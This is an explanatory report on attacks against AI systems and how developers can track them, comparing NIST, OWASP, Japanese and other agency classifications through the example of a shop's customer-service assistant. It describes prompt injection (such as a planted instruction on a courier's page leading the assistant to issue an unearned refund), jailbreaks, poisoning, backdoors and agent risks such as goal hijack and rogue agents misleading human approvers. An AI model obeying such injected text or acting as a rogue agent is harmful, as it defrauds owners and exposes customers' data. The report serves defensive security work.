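# New attacks on AI systems and how developers can track them at each stage of development

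## AI systems, how they are built, and the duty to follow new attacks

An attack on an AI system is a deliberate attempt to make the system act against its owner's wishes, extract information from it, or stop it from working. An AI system includes a model, which is the part that has learned from data, and the software, data stores, tools and interfaces through which people use the model. An attacker may start from any of these parts.

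Many threats to AI systems apply to any computer system. A thief can steal an AI model without using any AI-specific method, for example by entering a company network through a faulty router and copying the file that holds the model. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AIシステムに対する既知の攻撃と影響* (2026), an overview of known attacks from a body within Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), covers attacks that interfere with a model's training or use, or that exploit or alter its inputs and outputs. It leaves out thefts like the one above but assumes that developers guard against them. As examples of the harm that the attacks it covers can cause, the institute gives a diagnostic system whose training data leak, violating people's privacy, and a self-driving car whose abnormal output leads to a life-threatening accident.

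### The parts of a customer-service assistant

Suppose an online shop has an assistant on its website. A customer asks where a parcel is, and the assistant looks up the order in the shop's database, opens the courier's tracking page and writes a reply.

The reply comes from a large language model (LLM), which produces text, code or calls to tools. Developers train an LLM in two phases. Pre-training on a very large body of text gives it a general ability with language, and post-training adjusts it to a subject or to the behaviour its makers want. The texts used in both phases are the training data. For this assistant, they might include several thousand old conversations between customers and staff, with names and addresses unless somebody removed them. Training produces a set of parameters, the numbers that determine the model's output, and there is no simple way to look up what a given text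 contributed to them.

Before the model receives a customer's question, the software around it combines the question with other text. The combined text begins with the system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the company that runs the assistant, such as never to discuss other customers' orders. The software then searches a document store, which holds the returns policy and the product manuals, and adds passages that fit the question. Engineers call this technique retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The model can also call tools, which are functions in other programs. One tool queries the order database, another fetches a web page, and a shop willing to take more risk might add one that issues refunds. The interface is whatever outsiders can send messages through, which here means a chat window and perhaps a connection for other companies' software.

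The model receives all of this as a single sequence of text, even though the company wrote the system prompt, the customer wrote the question, and a stranger may have written the web page. An LLM does not separate commands from data as firmly as conventional programs can.

The assistant also keeps changing after training ends. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *AI Guidelines for Business Appendix Ver1.01* (2025) lists further training, new prompts, memory, retrieval and extra tools as ways to update a system, and such updates can come during development, provision or use. A shop that adds the refund tool in October is running a different system from the one it tested in June, even if the model file is the same.

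### Who does what, and when

*AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, 2026) is Japan's general guidance for companies that work with AI. It distinguishes developers, who build or train models and systems, from providers, who put them into products and services, and business users, who use them at work. In the shop's case, an AI company trains the LLM, a software firm connects it to the databases and tools and sells the result as a service, and the shop uses that service. The shop's customers fall outside the three roles, as do the companies and people who supply training data. One company can hold several roles. A retailer that adapts a model and builds its own assistant is developer, provider and user at once, so it can't wait for another company to fix problems.

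The work passes through four stages.

| Stage | What happens to the assistant | Who mostly does it |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and design | The team chooses a model and decides what the assistant may read and do | The provider for the assistant, the developer for the model |
| Data and training | People collect and clean text, train the model and adapt it to customer service | The developer, and the provider if it does further training of its own |
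| Testing before release | Testers examine the model alone, then the whole system with its database and tools attached | The developer for the model, the provider for the assembled service |
| Operation | The assistant answers customers while staff watch the logs, update documents and repair faults | The provider for a service, the user for a system it runs itself |

The same ministries' *Outline of “AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2”* (2026) starts its chart of this work with data collection. Planning should come before that, because someone has to decide early what the assistant may read and do, and that decision limits what an attacker could gain.

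Who is responsible for operating an AI system depends on what the shop bought. According to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, a system delivered to the user becomes the user's property, and the user is then responsible for running it. If the shop buys only a service, the provider keeps the system and runs it. When a new attack becomes public, a shop that rents its assistant may therefore be able to switch it off but usually cannot repair it.

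### What an attacker can damage

Security specialists sort the damage by three properties that a system ought to have: confidentiality, integrity and availability.

Confidentiality means that only people entitled to information can access it. The assistant would breach it by letting one customer obtain another's address from the order database. The system prompt, the old conversations in the training data and the model itself may need the same protection. Integrity means that data and behaviour stay as their owners intended. A forged manual in the document store violates it, as does a web page whose text leads the assistant to refund an order that nobody returned. Availability means that the system works when people need it. Someone who floods the assistant with requests that take a lot of computing time may leave real customers without a reply, or leave the provider with a bill it cannot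 pay.

Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, link eleven major types of attack to these properties, but the match is not one to one. In the 2025 appendix to version 1.1 of the Guidelines, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications reproduces a national research institute's table of damage and causes. The table lists data poisoning, which is tampering with training data, as a cause of malfunction, wasted computing resources and leaks of sensitive information from the training data, so a developer who treats poisoning only as a cause of malfunction will miss two of its possible effects.

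### Why the list of attacks keeps changing

Adding parts to an AI system gives attackers new places to start. For example, a tracking page can mislead an assistant only if the assistant opens web pages. In March 2026 the ministries explained why they were revising the Guidelines in *AI事業者ガイドラインの令和７年度更新内容* (2026). The advisers whose opinions they collected pointed to the spread of AI agents, which plan and take actions through tools with some independence from their users, and of "physical AI", which acts on the world through machines. The advisers saw more cases of AI risks becoming real as these systems spread.

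The first entries in IPA's *AIセキュリティ短信 2026年 6月号* (2026), a digest of security news, include one about a weakness through which an AI agent could leak spreadsheet data. Another is about attackers compromising Axios, a package of ready-made code that many web programs use. This was an attack on the supply chain, meaning the outside data, models, software packages and tools from which developers build a system. Such an attack could expose a developer even if the model had no faults.

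Even a helpful feature can give attackers a way in. The ministries' *Outline of “AI Guidelines for Business Appendix Ver1.2”* (2026) lists automatically writing FAQ pages from past inquiries as a use of generative AI. A shop that did this would fill its document store with text derived from strangers' messages.

Attackers also study defences. Once a company puts a filter in front of its assistant, outsiders can probe it for inputs it misses. A filter that stopped every attack known in spring may miss some of those known by autumn, even if nobody has changed it.

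Nobody can fully specify how the model will behave. The programmer of the order database can list the requests it should accept and check that the code refuses the rest. No such list is possible for an LLM, because it accepts any text. Models process text in fragments called tokens, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>94</sup> different twenty-token messages, of which testers will try only a tiny fraction.

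Testing is harder because the same input can produce different results. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications lists these "stochastic outputs" among the properties of machine learning systems that call for better methods of security analysis. If a harmful message succeeds once in a hundred attempts on average, a single test will very probably find nothing wrong, but an attacker who sends the message a hundred times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming the attempts are independent. The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) also cites differences from ordinary software to justify a separate code for AI. It points to data poisoning, indirect prompt injection (in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads), and differences in how operators manage data.

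It is easier to establish that the list is growing than how fast. IPA's *AI セキュリティ短信 2026 年 8 月号* (2026) runs to 58 pages for the nine weeks from 8 June to 10 August 2026, but its length is better evidence of how much a security team has to read than of how many new attacks there are. The digest also covers AI as a tool for defenders, criminals' use of AI and AI safety in general, and IPA does not vouch for the accuracy of the reports it summarises.

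### The duty in Japan's guidelines

The Japanese ministries' Guidelines state, in their provisional English translation, that "new attack methods to AI systems are increasing on a daily basis" and that developers should therefore identify the points to note in each step of development. The ministries give no figures for "daily", so the phrase is best taken loosely. Kiribuchi and colleagues fit the major known attacks into eleven types, which suggests that most new reports will be variants of known attacks, or old methods used against new products, though an unfamiliar type could still appear.

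Providers also have a duty to follow the latest risks at each step of provision and to consider how to deal with vulnerabilities. Business users have a lighter specific security duty, which is to follow the provider's security instructions and take care not to enter confidential information improperly. But a general principle on checking new attack methods applies to all three roles.

The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications gives developers a little more detail on the duty in the appendix to version 1.1. It says they should keep up with the latest trends and work with providers to monitor vulnerabilities, incidents, new risks and misuse after release, and it suggests sources, from research papers to a vulnerability database. The main text also refers readers to the British-led guidelines of 2023 for methods. The ministry gives more specific measures for LLMs in the annex to a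 separate technical guideline, *AI のセキュリティ確保のための技術的対策に係るガイドライン 別添（付属資料）* (2026). It asks developers to train models to resist illegitimate instructions, and providers to strengthen system prompts and check inputs, outputs and outside data.

None of the duties in the Guidelines is legally binding. The ministries chose soft law because legislation lags behind the technology and detailed rules might hold back innovation. They ask companies to match their effort to the risk, and they keep revising the text. Version 1.2, of 31 March 2026, was the fourth in two years. The ministries warn that a company may still lose business if society judges its efforts insufficient, and companies that operate abroad must obey the law there.

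The ministries ask companies to recognise that vulnerabilities "cannot be completely eliminated", since subtle changes to a model's input may lead to unintended decisions. They expect companies to take measures that are reasonable for the technological level of the time. This standard changes over time, so a company that stops following new attacks will lose track of what counts as reasonable. The shop cannot guarantee that no message will ever mislead its assistant, so it has to limit what a misled assistant can do, for instance by having a member of staff approve every refund.

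The ministries list the duty to follow new attacks under "After developing AI", even though its wording concerns each step of development. They list the neighbouring item, on security measures throughout development, under "When developing AI". A developer who works through the items in order could easily put off following new attacks until the product is finished.

The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications says in the same appendix that developers who add security functions late, or run a security tool just before shipment, may have to redo much of their work at great expense. Suppose the software firm behind the shop's assistant first reads about attacks delivered through web pages a week before launch. By then every tool may be running under a single account that can read all customers' orders. The firm has to redesign the access rights, rewrite the tools and repeat its tests,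 or launch with a weakness it knows about. If the report instead concerns poisoned training data, the firm may have to retrain the model, and if it kept no record of its data, it cannot even tell whether the report applies to it.

The heading makes some sense, because no design team can prepare for the particulars of an attack published a year after release. The ministries ask companies to repeat their risk analysis once a system is in operation, and sometimes the fix will be to change a decision made at an earlier stage. If the shop's provider receives a report of a new attack in the assistant's second year, the team may have to reconsider a design question, such as whether the assistant needs to open any web page other than the courier's.

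## The main kinds of attack

When the shop's provider hears of a new attack, its team must work out what kind of attack it is before they can tell whether the assistant is exposed. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks in detail for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards. Kiribuchi and colleagues drew heavily on this classification for their own list of eleven types.

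NIST published the classification in March 2025 as voluntary guidance. Vassilev (2025) called it "maintained annually" in slides from that spring, *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, but in early December 2026 NIST's web page for the classification by Vassilev and colleagues still showed no newer edition. The web page has a notice from June 2025 about an error on page x, the first page of the index of attacks. NIST plans to correct the error in a future update, but until then it is worth checking any reference numbers copied from the index against the main text.

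### How NIST sorts attacks

Vassilev and colleagues begin with the type of system. A predictive system makes a judgement, such as whether an e-mail is spam or what a road sign means. A generative system produces text, images or other content. The shop's assistant is generative, but the shop may also use a predictive model to score orders for fraud. Predictive systems still made up most industrial uses of AI when NIST published their report.

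Attacks also differ by stage. An attacker can interfere while a developer trains the model or after the model is in use.

Attacks also differ by the attacker's goal, which may be to break availability, integrity or privacy. "Privacy" here covers what most security specialists call confidentiality, so it includes the theft of a model's design as well as the exposure of personal data. Generative systems add a fourth goal, misuse, in which the attacker gets round restrictions the owner has placed on the system.

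Vassilev and colleagues also classify attacks by the attacker's access. For generative systems, they name four kinds of access: control over some of the training data, control over the model's parameters, the ability to send queries, and control over outside resources that the model reads during use. For predictive systems, they also consider whether the attacker can change the program code, the trained model's inputs, or the labels (the correct answers attached to training examples).

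Finally, attackers differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, they know everything about the system, including its training data and design. In a black-box attack, they know little or nothing about it and work through the ordinary interface. Grey-box attacks fall in between. Few real attackers have full knowledge, but testers assume it to see how a system holds up in the worst case. White-box testing also covers adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence.

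Suppose a stranger plants instructions on the courier's tracking page to make the assistant issue a refund. In NIST's terms, this is an attack on a generative system in use. The stranger aims to violate the system's integrity, has access through an outside resource they control, and may know nothing about the model.

The index gives each attack a number, which helps two companies make sure they mean the same thing. But it is awkward to use because it repeats an attack under each goal the attack can serve, so its 36 entries have only 23 different numbers. Kiribuchi and colleagues complain that model poisoning has three numbers while two other numbers describe identical attacks, and they sort attacks by technique instead. The generative half of the index also has no entry for model extraction, although the main text describes it for LLMs, so chatbot developers should read both halves.

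### What each attack needs and what it damages

In an evasion attack, an attacker makes a small change to an input so that a trained model gives the wrong output. The attacker must control part of the model's input, such as an uploaded photograph or a road sign, and the attack is easier if they know details of the model or can query it many times. Vassilev and colleagues cite stop signs that vision systems misclassified as speed limit signs. The system keeps running but gives a wrong answer, so the attack compromises its integrity.

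Data poisoning takes place before the model is finished. The attacker needs access to some of the training data, and controlling a public website that the developer collects data from may be enough. Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything, which can amount to a loss of availability, and some changes its answers on only a few subjects, which violates integrity. With a backdoor, the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger the attacker chose, so the attacker needs access to both the training data and a later input. A forged manual in the shop's document store is different because the model reads it during use and never trains on it. Vassilev and colleagues treat that as indirect prompt injection.

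An attacker can also supply a tampered model. Many companies build on models made by others, so the attacker can publish one with a backdoor and wait for somebody to download it. NIST calls this model poisoning. The attacker must control the model's parameters or file before the victim adopts it, but doesn't need access to the victim's systems. The attack compromises the model's integrity, and it can do much more damage if the file contains malicious code that takes over the victim's computer.

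Direct prompt injection requires access only to the chat window, where the attacker types text that conflicts with the company's standing instructions. The attacker may get the model to reveal its system prompt or other confidential text that the company's software has given it. If the model can call tools, the attacker may also get it to change records or take other actions the company never intended.

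In indirect prompt injection, the attacker only needs to control something the model will read, such as a web page, an email or a document, and does not have to send the assistant a message. The attack can damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, depending on what the system can read and do. The victim is often an ordinary user, who may have made only a routine request, such as asking where a parcel is.

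A jailbreak makes a model disregard its safety rules. The attacker is usually the user and works through the normal interface. The developer loses control over what the model will produce, even if no data leaks, and the harm may fall on outsiders, such as the recipient of a fraudulent letter the model helped write. If the developer has published the model's parameters or offers further training as a service, people may be able to retrain the model to remove its refusals altogether.

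Model extraction means copying a model's abilities by querying it many times and studying the answers. The attacker needs access to the interface, and it helps if the output includes details such as the probability the model assigned to each word. The developer loses the confidentiality of a model that may have been very expensive to train. The attacker can also use the copy to practise other attacks unobserved. NIST's glossary limits the term to extracting details of a model's design and parameters, whereas Kiribuchi and colleagues also include imitating its behaviour. They point out that developers use much the same technique to make smaller versions of their own models, and that the difference is whether the person copying the model has permission.

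Queries can expose training data too. An attacker may find out whether a person's record was in the data, infer general facts about the collection, or get a model to repeat passages word for word. Some methods also require access to the model's internal information. The people in the data lose their privacy. For example, the shop's assistant could repeat an address from an old customer conversation even if nobody could get into the order database.

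An overload attack makes an AI system less available, more expensive for the provider to run, or both. The attacker sends requests or plants text that the model will read. In *AIセキュリティ分科会取りまとめ* (AI Security Subcommittee, 2025), an expert group under Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications describes inputs that demand heavy computation, attacks that keep a model producing output or calling tools, and floods of requests that exhaust the provider's usage limit.

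| Attack | What the attacker must reach | Main loss | Stage at which it enters | NIST numbers (NISTAML) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | An input that the model judges | Integrity | Operation | .022, .025 |
| Data poisoning | Training data, and for a backdoor a later input too | Integrity or availability, sometimes confidentiality | Data and training | .012, .013, .021, .023, .024 |
| Tampered model | The model or its file before the developer adopts it | Integrity, or everything on the computer if the file contains malicious code | Data and training | .011, .026, .051 |
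| Direct prompt injection | The interface | Confidentiality or integrity | Operation | .018, .035 |
| Indirect prompt injection | Material that the model reads during use | Confidentiality, integrity or availability | Operation | .015, .027, .036, .039 |
| Jailbreak | The interface, or the means to retrain the model | Control over what the model produces | Operation | No number of its own; within .018 |
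| Model extraction | The interface, usually for many queries | Confidentiality of the model | Operation | .031 |
| Leakage of training data | The interface, sometimes the model's internal information | Confidentiality of the data | Operation | .032, .033, .034, .038 |
| Overload | The interface, or material that the model reads | Availability and money | Operation | .014 |

No attack in the table enters during planning or testing, but decisions made in planning determine which of the attacks matter. The stages also overlap if a company keeps training its model on what customers write, because an attacker can then poison the training data through the chat window. Training data leak during operation, but the weakness may have arisen earlier, when somebody left names in the data.

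The subcommittee's draft guideline concentrates on prompt injection and overload because an attacker can carry out both just by entering text, which makes an actual attack relatively likely. It gives less space to poisoning and tampered models, which need some preparation, and to model extraction, which needs persistent access. These priorities make sense for a public chatbot, but less so for a company that downloads a new model every month.

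### Starting from the damage

NIST's categories suit a reader who already knows the attack, but an engineer who sees only that something has gone wrong needs to work backwards from the damage to its cause. The table that the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications reproduces in the appendix to Japan's guidelines is better for this, because it matches kinds of damage with their possible causes and separates threats specific to machine learning from ordinary attacks. For example, if a rival obtains the shop's fraud model, the rival may have extracted it through queries, or an intruder may have copied the file. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the underlying computers to conventional cybersecurity classifications, so a team that used only the NIST categories might never check for an intruder.

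The classifications also disagree about what poisoned data can do. Kiribuchi and colleagues link poisoning to two of the three effects in the Japanese table, malfunction and leaks, but attribute the third, wasted computing, to tampered models and overload. The predictive half of NIST's index lists data poisoning under availability and integrity but not privacy, although the main text describes research in which poisoning helped attackers infer facts about a training set.

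These disagreements are less serious than they look. Kiribuchi and colleagues, for instance, built their table from published experiments and say it does not show everything the attacks can do. If the table doesn't link an attack to a type of damage, that may only mean they found no experiment showing the link, so a developer should not treat the gap as proof that the attack can't cause that damage.

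### Whether a jailbreak is a prompt injection

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation known for its ranked lists of security risks. In its 2025 list for LLM applications, it classifies jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection in which the attacker's input makes the model disregard its safety protocols entirely. The subcommittee quotes and follows this definition.

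NIST has changed its definitions. In the 2024 edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues defined a jailbreak as a direct prompt injection for the purpose of abuse, which is close to OWASP's view. In the 2025 edition, they introduced a broader term, the direct prompting attack, for any attack that a system's main user carries out by querying it. They now define a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack that aims to get round restrictions on output, and direct prompt injection as one in which the user's text competes with more trusted instructions, such as a system prompt.

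NIST's new definitions separate two cases that OWASP combines. If someone sends a harmful request to a model with no system prompt and gets past the refusals it learned in training, the new wording makes this a jailbreak but not clearly a prompt injection, because the application had no instructions to override. NIST's 2025 edition isn't consistent, however. Jailbreaks still share a number with prompt injection, and the section on indirect prompt injection describes jailbreaking as one of its techniques, although the glossary defines a jailbreak as a direct attack.

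Kiribuchi and colleagues observe that "prompt injection" and "jailbreak" often refer to the same attack. They prefer "prompt injection" because it describes the method, whereas "jailbreak" describes the result, and they list bypassing safeguards as an impact that several methods can have. This is the clearest of the three approaches because it allows for a prompt injection that breaks no safety rule. For example, text on a web page could cause the assistant to refund an order, which breaks no safety rule because the assistant is supposed to issue refunds.

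The choice of words affects how developers read test results. A supplier may report that its model resists nearly all jailbreaks when it has tested only whether the model refuses harmful requests from its user. That result is very little evidence of how the model would handle hostile text on the tracking page. Before relying on it, the shop's provider should ask who sent the hostile text in the test and what counted as success.

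### OWASP's lists

OWASP's 2025 list for LLM applications came out in November 2024, according to Trend Micro's *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?*. OWASP (2026) replaced it with a new edition on 3 August 2026. The rankings below come from HackerOne's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLMs 2025* and SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

| Risk | Rank in 2025 list | Rank in 2026 list |
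|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 |
| System prompt leakage (2025), hidden context exposure (2026) | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 |

The row for system prompts is based on the assumption that "hidden context exposure" is the successor to "system prompt leakage", as the names suggest. Unbounded consumption covers what is listed as overload in the earlier table. Vector and embedding weaknesses relate to the search technique used in document stores like the shop's.

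OWASP ranks risks, and some of them are not attacks. A model can produce misinformation without an attacker. Excessive agency is a design fault in which a system has more power to act than its job requires, and improper output handling means that other software accepts the model's output without checking it. Developers may find such entries more useful than NIST's because they identify something a developer can change. However, none of the ten headings mentions evasion or model extraction, so the list would give little help to a company that runs a fraud model.

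Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection ranked first again in 2026 despite relatively few recorded incidents. The ranking reflects experts' judgement of the danger rather than a count of cases. They may be right to worry, since a company may not notice or report a successful injection.

In December 2025 OWASP added a separate list for applications built on AI agents, its first on the subject according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025). The software company Respan explains in *OWASP LLM Top 10* that the LLM list applies while the model is a component inside an application, and the agentic list applies once the model can call tools, keep memories between sessions and set off further consequences. Many real incidents fall near the boundary, and OWASP advises developers to read both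 lists. The shop's assistant is a borderline case, and the refund tool would make the agentic list more relevant to it.

### How the classifications have grown

FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* includes agent goal hijack, in which an attacker turns an agent towards their own purpose, along with supply chain weaknesses and unexpected code execution. These extend risks that developers of LLM applications already knew. Other headings, such as memory poisoning and insecure communication between agents, depend on parts that a simple chatbot doesn't have. The length of OWASP's lists can't show growth, because each has ten entries by design.

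Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* (2025) describes three more. In a cascading failure, one agent's error spreads through the agents connected to it. In human-agent trust exploitation, an agent's confident explanation misleads a person into approving something dangerous. Rogue agents are compromised agents that act against their original purpose. Misplaced trust could weaken the shop's plan to have staff approve every refund, because the approval offers little protection if the employee sees only the assistant's account of why the refund is due.

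NIST's two editions show a similar change. In the 2023 edition, published in January 2024, Vassilev and colleagues mentioned agents only as one item in a list of common uses of LLMs. In the 2025 edition, they gave agents a short section and warned that an attacker who hijacks one might run programs or take data from the environment it runs in. They also added the index, a section on benchmarks for testing vulnerability, and accounts of real-world evasion and poisoning attacks.

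Some revisions narrowed the classification. In the 2023 edition, the fourth goal for attackers of generative systems was "abuse", which meant using a system for their own ends, such as spreading hate speech. The 2025 edition replaced this with "misuse", which requires the attacker to get around a technical restriction. Producing propaganda with an unrestricted model therefore fits the old category but not the new one.

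The 2023 edition also had a section on model files that run malicious code when a program opens them. The 2025 edition has no such section, and the only supply chain attacks it covers are those that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning. The danger remains, so a developer who reads only the 2025 edition would miss a relevant warning. Vassilev still described the danger in the spring 2025 slides, and Kiribuchi and colleagues list it separately as code injection.

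New classifications of attacks on agents may become outdated even faster. In December 2025, the same month OWASP published its agentic list, the subcommittee left agents out of its draft guideline. It said the technology was developing so rapidly that nobody could yet give a lasting account of which threats and countermeasures were specific to agents. Vassilev and colleagues had also written in March that security research on agents was in its early stages.

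OWASP and the subcommittee agreed that agents carry risks, but their documents had different purposes. OWASP can reorder its top ten in the next edition, while a ministry's guideline has to remain usable because companies build their procedures around it. Waiting to give advice on agents meant that companies already deploying them had to look elsewhere. The subcommittee directed them to an earlier OWASP document on threats to agents. It also warned that agents might bring different or more severe threats, and asked the ministry to add to the guideline as the technology develops.

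## Following national security and cybersecurity agencies

Official advice on AI agents arrived about five months after OWASP's list of December 2025. On 1 May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) emailed its subscribers a link to *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*. CISA (2026) wrote it with the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. If someone at the shop's provider had subscribed, they could have read it that morning for free.

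### Who publishes, and under what name

In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, advises companies and the public on protecting computer systems. The AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a research body within the science ministry that tests advanced models.

In the United States, CISA defends civilian government networks and warns companies about threats. The NSA collects foreign intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive systems. On the page for its *Super Intelligence Security Center*, the NSA defines the centre's field as protecting systems "from learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". The centre serves national security systems and defence suppliers rather than businesses in general, but anyone can read what it publishes.

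NIST, the US standards agency, also runs the *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (CAISI), which it describes as industry's main contact in the US government for testing commercial AI systems. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers, evaluates capabilities that might threaten national security, and looks for backdoors in rival countries' systems.

CAISSI began as the AI Safety Institute (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026) and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered executive agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI". CAISSI then took its current name, and the NSA's AI Security Center changed its name too. The order defines the new term using the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, so the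 subject matter is the same.

The change has made US publications harder to search. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found both terms in use on departments' websites, sometimes on the same page. NIST has left its older documents unchanged. Anyone who filters a feed by keyword therefore needs the old and new terms, both abbreviated and in full. "SI" alone is a poor search term at NIST, because the agency also works on the International System of Units, which has the same abbreviation.

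Japan divides the work among several bodies. IPA issues urgent security notices as well as its digest, and the Japan AI Safety Institute publishes guides to testing as well as its overview of known attacks. The National Cybersecurity Office, in the Cabinet Secretariat, coordinates national policy and sets security standards for government bodies. It replaced NISC in July 2025, so earlier documents use the old name.

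ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, supports member states and surveys threats every year. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) publishes more technical papers on subjects such as evasion attacks on LLMs. The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) issues alerts and often leads joint guidance, including the 2026 paper on agents. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore published guidelines on securing AI systems in October 2024, with a companion guide of practical measures.

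### Alerts, guidance, standards and test results

An alert describes a fault that attackers are exploiting or could soon exploit. It normally names a product, the affected versions and a fix, so an engineer can act on it the same day. Alerts work well for the ordinary software around a model, such as the Axios package that attackers compromised, but badly for jailbreaks, because a new way of wording a request has no version number and may succeed against several companies' models at once. A provider that reads only alerts could keep every package up to date and still miss a new form of prompt injection.

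Guidance covers a whole class of systems and takes months to write. It is most useful to people who are still making design decisions. A standard turns similar advice into requirements that a customer can put in a contract and an auditor can check.

NIST lists CAISI assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro, from April 2026, and of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. Such results can help a company choose a model, but only if the test measured the risk the company is concerned about. DualChem, which the company Scale AI built in partnership with CAISSI, consists of 600 chemistry questions about work that could serve good or harmful ends. According to FedScoop, it measures how much help models give and where their safeguards fall short. The shop could not use it to find out whether a courier's web page could mislead its assistant.

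| Body | Most useful product | Rhythm | Binding force | Stage it serves best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC (UK) | Guidance and technical blog posts | Irregular | Advice | Planning and design |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Test results and research | Irregular | None | Testing |
| CISA (US) | Alerts, joint guidance | Alerts as needed | Advice for companies; its directives bind civilian federal agencies | Operation |
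| NSA's security centre (US) | Joint guidance | A few papers a year | Advice for companies | Planning, data and training |
| NIST (US) | Classification of attacks, security controls | Drafts and revisions over years | Its main controls bind federal agencies; voluntary for others | Planning and design |
| CAISSI (US) | Test results, draft testing practices | Irregular | Voluntary | Testing |
| IPA (Japan) | Urgent notices, AI security digest | Notices as needed; digest about every two months | Advice | Operation |
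| Japan AI Safety Institute | Guides to testing and known attacks | Irregular | Advice | Planning, testing |
| National Cybersecurity Office (Japan) | National policy, standards for government | Periodic revisions | Its standards bind government bodies | Planning and design |
| ENISA (EU) | Survey of threats | Yearly | Advice | Planning and design |
| BSI (Germany) | Technical papers | Irregular | Its AI papers are advice | Planning, testing |
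| ASD's ACSC (Australia) | Alerts, joint guidance | Alerts as needed | Advice for companies | Planning, operation |
| Cyber Security Agency of Singapore | Guidelines and companion guide | Occasional additions | Voluntary | All four |

The agencies in the table cover data and training the least. The NSA and its partners published a joint paper on securing AI data in May 2025, but none of the agencies regularly reports on poisoned data sets, so developers who train their own models will have to rely more on research.

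### The 2023 guidelines, stage by stage

Much of this advice goes back to *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which the NCSC published in November 2023. NCC Group's *News Reaction* (2023) reports 21 partner agencies from 17 countries, including Japan. The NCSC aimed the guidelines mainly at providers who use a model hosted by another organisation or access one through an external interface, such as the software firm behind the shop's assistant.

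The agencies grouped 17 recommendations under four headings: secure design, secure development, secure deployment, and secure operation and maintenance. ASD's ACSC (2023) also lists these headings on its site.

At the design stage, the agencies want staff to understand the threats to AI and the team to write a threat model, which describes what needs protecting, who might attack it and how. They also want the team to treat security as a design goal alongside performance, and to consider it when choosing a model. For the assistant, this would mean asking what a hostile web page could make it do, restricting the actions its output can trigger, and considering whether a simpler model would be enough.

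For secure development, the agencies advise developers to check where models, data and software come from, and to be ready to switch to an alternative if a supplier's product falls short. Developers should know where their assets are, including prompts and logs, and be able to restore a sound version after an attack. They should also document their data, models and prompts, and keep track of technical debt, the shortcuts that a team takes to finish sooner and must fix later. The agencies expect AI projects to build up a lot of technical debt because these projects move fast and have few settled conventions.

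Deployment covers the computers the system runs on, protection of the model against theft, and plans for incidents. The agencies tell developers to release a model only after a security evaluation, such as red teaming, in which authorised testers act as attackers. They also want the safest settings to be the default and users to be told about known weaknesses. Testing is a single item under deployment, but most companies schedule it as a separate stage, so a team that copied the four headings into its project plan could easily leave too little time for it.

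Once the system is running, the operator should log its inputs and watch for sudden or gradual changes in its behaviour. The agencies advise treating a major update as a new version and testing it again. They also ask companies to share what they learn and to give outside researchers a way to report weaknesses.

The agencies thus put learning about threats at the start of a project and exchanging news about them at the end. This is better than the order in Japan's Guidelines, where the duty to follow new attacks appears only under "After developing AI". But the agencies' advice is very general. They tell providers to log inputs, but not how long to keep the logs or what in them would count as suspicious.

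### From advice to requirements

The UK government published its code of practice on 31 January 2025, fourteen months after the guidelines. Its 13 principles keep most of the earlier recommendations, but add a separate principle for testing and a fifth stage for the end of a system's life, when old data and models need safe disposal. The code marks requirements with "shall" and recommendations with "should". It is voluntary, so the requirements bind only companies that choose to follow it. One requirement is to keep staff informed of the latest AI threats and any countermeasures.

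In 2025 ETSI, a European standards organisation whose members include companies and public bodies from around the world, published TS 104 223, a technical specification based on the code. It has the same 13 principles, and ETSI later adopted a version as a European Standard, EN 304 223. The content changed little, but customers outside Britain can more easily write an international standard into a contract than a British government document. The standard is voluntary unless a contract or a law refers to it.

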